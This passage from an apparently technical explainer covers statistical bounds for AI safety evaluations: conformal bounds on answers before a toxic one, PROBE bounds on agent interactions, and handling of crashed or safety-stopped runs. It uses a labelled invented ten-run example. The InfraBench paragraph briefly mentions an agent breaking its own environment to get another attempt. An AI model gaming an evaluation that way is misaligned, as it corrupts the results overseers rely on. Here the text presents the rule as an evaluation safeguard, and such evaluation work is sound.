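When stopping depends on earlier events and nobody recorded the stopping probabilities, researchers must estimate the weights. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2026) do this in *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, for predictions that use a person's history up to the time of the prediction. Using the history shortened the median prediction interval by up to 75% in simulations. But their guarantee is only asymptotic (it holds approximately in large samples), and their basic method also requires the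 estimated weights to approach the true ones.

### What the lower bound guarantees

With known weights, Davidov and colleagues can prove a guarantee for a finite number of prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to set the bounds, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

Here α is the target error rate of 0.10 and γ is the largest weight. The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same population as the old ones, but it doesn't require accurate predictions or independence between successive answers to a prompt.

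The square root can be large. In the main experiment, n was about 20,000 and γ was 2. These values guarantee 86% coverage with 95% confidence. With 500 prompts, the same formula would guarantee only 62%.

Limiting the weights also limits the bounds. With γ = 2, the maximum M is twice the average budget per prompt, so with an average budget of 10 answers per prompt, no bound can exceed 20, however safe the prompt is.

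The small model Llama 3.2 1B completed the beginnings of 99,442 sentences, and an automatic classifier labeled each completion as toxic or not. The full method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, and larger budgets gave higher and therefore more useful bounds. The unadjusted predictions were too cautious, and the design that ignored the prompt gave unreliable bounds at small budgets. In a separate test on simulated data, the unadjusted predictions instead overestimated the number of safe answers, while the full method's coverage was again close to 90%.

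The budget B covers only the adjustment of τ. Training the prediction model took 500 answers for each of nearly 50,000 prompts, or about 25 million of the roughly 30 million answers in the experiment. A team with a small total budget would therefore have to use a much weaker prediction model, which can make the bounds less useful. The researchers also treated the classifier's labels as correct, so the results apply to the first answer that the classifier flags.

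The 90% coverage is an average over prompts. If 80% of prompts are ordinary, for example, the bounds could hold for all of those and only half of the rest. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with especially high or low bounds and expecting 90% coverage among them. A safety team might well do this, for example by skipping further checks on prompts with high bounds.

### An upper bound on an agent's time to success

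Lotan and colleagues work on the opposite bound, the largest number of interactions an agent is likely to need for a task. Tasks arrive one at a time, and their method, PROBE, sets an upper bound U before each run. They want T to be at most U on, say, 90% of tasks.

If every run continued until it succeeded or reached its bound, adjusting later bounds would be simple. Each miss (a run that reaches its bound without success) would raise them, and each success within the bound would lower them a little. Running every task this way would take a lot of compute, so PROBE runs a task up to its bound with probability π and otherwise skips it.

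Each observed miss counts as 1/π misses. This is correct on average, but every skipped task counts as 0 and so lowers later bounds, although nobody has learned anything from it. PROBE therefore adds a correction based on ρ, the predicted chance of a miss:

e = miss/π + ρ × (1 − run/π)

"Run" is 1 if the task reached its bound or succeeded before then, and "miss" is 1 if it reached the bound without succeeding. Each is otherwise 0. The table shows e when π is 0.25 and ρ is 0.12.

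| What happened | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Task skipped | 0 | 0.12 |
| Success within the bound | 0 | −0.36 |
| No success by the bound | 4 | 3.64 |

If the true chance of a miss is 0.20, both columns average 0.20, even though ρ is wrong. The correction reduces the variance from 0.76 to 0.66.

PROBE then updates a number a, which determines how cautious the next bound is:

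new a = max(0, a + η × (e − α))

The step size η controls how quickly the bounds change, and a higher a gives higher bounds.

The budget rule limits the expected number of interactions. If C is the allowance per task, the sum of π × U over the first t tasks can't exceed t × C. When the bound U is 113 interactions and C is 15, PROBE can run about one task in eight. PROBE picks the value of π within the budget that has the smallest predicted shortfall in coverage.

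Actual spending can still exceed the allowance by chance. For a strict limit, Lotan and colleagues suggest reserving enough budget to cover the whole bound before each run and stopping when the remaining budget is too small for the next task. They claim no coverage for tasks after that point.

### PROBE's coverage in experiments

The main test used logs of software-repair agents, with ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks and an allowance of 15 interactions per task. The baseline used the weighted errors without the correction based on ρ.

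| Target | Unadjusted predictions | Baseline | PROBE | Average bound, baseline | Average bound, PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 89.5% | 258 | 113 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 95.1% | 84.1% | 229 | 90 |
| 80% | 69.8% | 91.3% | 79.6% | 192 | 80 |

PROBE's coverage is within a percentage point of each target, and its bounds are less than half as high as the baseline's. The baseline is so cautious largely because Lotan and colleagues added a penalty that counts each skipped task as a miss. Without the penalty, the baseline covers only 84.2% at the 90% target, with an average bound of 85. They added the penalty because their software keeps τ between 0 and 1, which can cut off the large corrections that should follow an observed miss. PROBE comes closest to the target with or without the penalty, but the penalty explains part of the gap in the table.

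T is the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent solved the task, so the test also doesn't measure time to success. In a second test, on medical searches, T is the number of relevant documents for each query. These tests show that the method can set good bounds on a partly hidden number, but every T in them is finite.

The time to success, T, is infinite on any task the agent would never solve, however long it ran. Finite upper bounds on T can therefore hold for no more than the share of tasks the agent would eventually solve. If an agent would solve only 60% of its tasks, no method can give finite bounds that hold for 90% of them.

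PROBE's guarantee holds on average over the tasks in the stream. Unlike the guarantee for unsafe answers, it allows the mix of tasks to change over time. But it includes an allowance for chance that is large for short streams. If π can be as low as 0.1, this allowance is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 2.4 points after 100,000, at 95% confidence. For a stream of 1,000 tasks, the measured coverage is therefore more informative than the guarantee.

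The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual tasks. An employee who sees a bound of 113 interactions can't conclude that the task has a 90% chance of finishing by then, because the bounds may hold almost always for routine repairs and much less often for unusual ones.

### Crashes and safety stops need their own records

Random caps do nothing about crashes or safety stops. Suppose a random draw lets half of the runs continue to a late step, but infrastructure failures end 27% of those first, the share that Buchanan and colleagues lost on Terminal-Bench. The chance of observing a late success is then 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.365, so each observed late success should count as 2.74 successes instead of 2. The evaluator knows the 0.5 exactly but has to estimate the 0.73, which requires the usual assumption about why runs crashed.

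The log should therefore record the cause and time of every stop, and the evaluator should decide in advance how to treat each cause. For example, *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts timeouts, missing patches and failed tests as failures within the fixed budget. It doesn't count provider, runner and grading faults, but reports them as attrition.

It also helps to record when the agent began to act. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks and servers, repeats a run if the environment fails before the agent starts work. Repeating these runs doesn't bias the results towards short runs, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Once work begins, the run counts, so an agent can't get another try by breaking its own environment. If the damage prevents the tests from running, the agent gets a zero and the report lists the run separately.

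*SWE-Residual* (2026) restarts a run after a network or container failure, which can favor short runs. If only the grading fails, it regrades the saved final state where possible, which is safer because the agent had already finished its work. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) keeps one valid attempt per task instead of the best retry, so an agent can't gain from extra attempts.

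Reporting the number of planned runs takes almost no effort and lets readers calculate how much the missing runs could change the results. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action* (2026), 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs received a score, so the 11 missing runs could change the overall success rate by at most 0.53 percentage points.

### A reporting standard

Bouke proposes that safety evaluations of agents report, as a minimum, the unit for counting attempts, the budget, whether the agent knows the budget, and at least the number of events at each step. He also proposes recording safe stops and exhausted budgets as outcomes separate from failure. Of the 102 evaluations he examined, 90 didn't report whether the agent knew its budget, 58 didn't record safe stops separately, and only 20 released complete step-by-step records.

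A survival analysis also needs the number of runs at risk, the rerun rule and the bounds. The table gives a full report for the ten invented runs, including invented entries on reruns and on what the agent knew.

| Item | Report for the ten runs |
|---|---|
| Question | How often would the agent succeed within 100 steps if no crash or safety stop interrupted it? |
| Unit of time | Agent steps |
| Caps | 100 steps for every run, set in advance and known to the agent |
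| Runs | 10 planned, 10 started |
| Successes | Steps 12, 20, 35 and 60 |
| Crashes | Steps 15 and 30 |
| Safety stops | Steps 25 and 40 |
| Runs that reached the cap | 2 |
| At risk just before each success | 10, 8, 5 and 3 |
| Success curve | 0.10 from step 12, 0.21 from step 20, 0.37 from step 35, 0.58 from step 60 |
| 95% interval at step 100 | 0.25 to 0.93, with independent censoring |
| Main assumption | Stopped runs had the same prospects as runs that continued; no evidence for the safety stops |
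| Bounds at step 100 | 0.40 to 0.80, with no assumption about the stopped runs |
| Result with the safety filter on | 0.48, with crashes as independent censoring |
| Rerun rule | No reruns or continuations |

Most of these entries can be computed from a file with one row per run, listing the task, cap, stopping time and cause. If evaluators publish that file, readers who disagree about the safety stops can calculate their own estimates. For a benchmark with thousands of runs, evaluators should also report at-risk counts at regular budgets, such as every 10 steps, separately for each group of tasks with the same cap.

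The question comes first because the bounds also depend on it. For a company that will keep the safety filter on, only the outcomes of the two crashed runs are unknown, and the bounds narrow to 0.40 to 0.60.

### When the result supports a decision

Often, a decision depends only on whether the success rate is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, the four stopped runs can't change the decision for this set of runs, because the whole range from 0.40 to 0.80 lies above it. This is true whether or not the safety filter stopped promising runs.

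With a threshold of 0.50, the result depends on the stopped runs. The rate is 0.40 if none of them would have succeeded, exactly 0.50 if one would have, and 0.60 if two would have. The expected number of successes among them is 1.8 under Kaplan–Meier, but an evaluator who relies on this estimate has to explain why independent censoring is plausible when a safety filter stops the runs.

These comparisons apply only to the ten runs. The agent's success rate over many runs is less certain, because another ten runs could easily have gone differently. The table shows the range after adding 95% sampling error at both ends, assuming that larger sets of runs have the same shares of successes and early stops.

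| Runs | Bounds from the stopped runs | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.82 |

With ten runs, the agent's true rate could be below the 0.30 threshold. With 100, the lower end of the interval is 0.303, just above it. But if 40% of runs keep stopping early, no number of additional runs would show whether the true rate is above or below 0.50.

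If we assume that crashes are independent and that the filter tends to stop promising runs, the range narrows to 0.58 to 0.73, as shown earlier. The whole range is above 0.50, but the sampling error in ten runs is still too large to support the claim that the agent usually succeeds.

The decision determines which end of the range matters. A customer who will buy the agent only if it solves at least half of its tasks should look at the lower end. A safety team that will restrict the agent unless its success rate on a dangerous task is clearly below 0.50 should look at the upper end. Based on the ten runs, the customer has no good reason to buy yet, nor does the safety team have one to lift the restriction.

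Before starting new runs, the evaluator should check whether the interrupted ones can resume. Runs 2, 4, 5 and 7 had 85, 75, 70 and 60 steps left, so finishing all four would take at most 290 steps, fewer than three new runs that reach the cap. If the interruptions did no damage, finishing these runs would replace the range of 0.40 to 0.80 with a single success rate for the ten runs.
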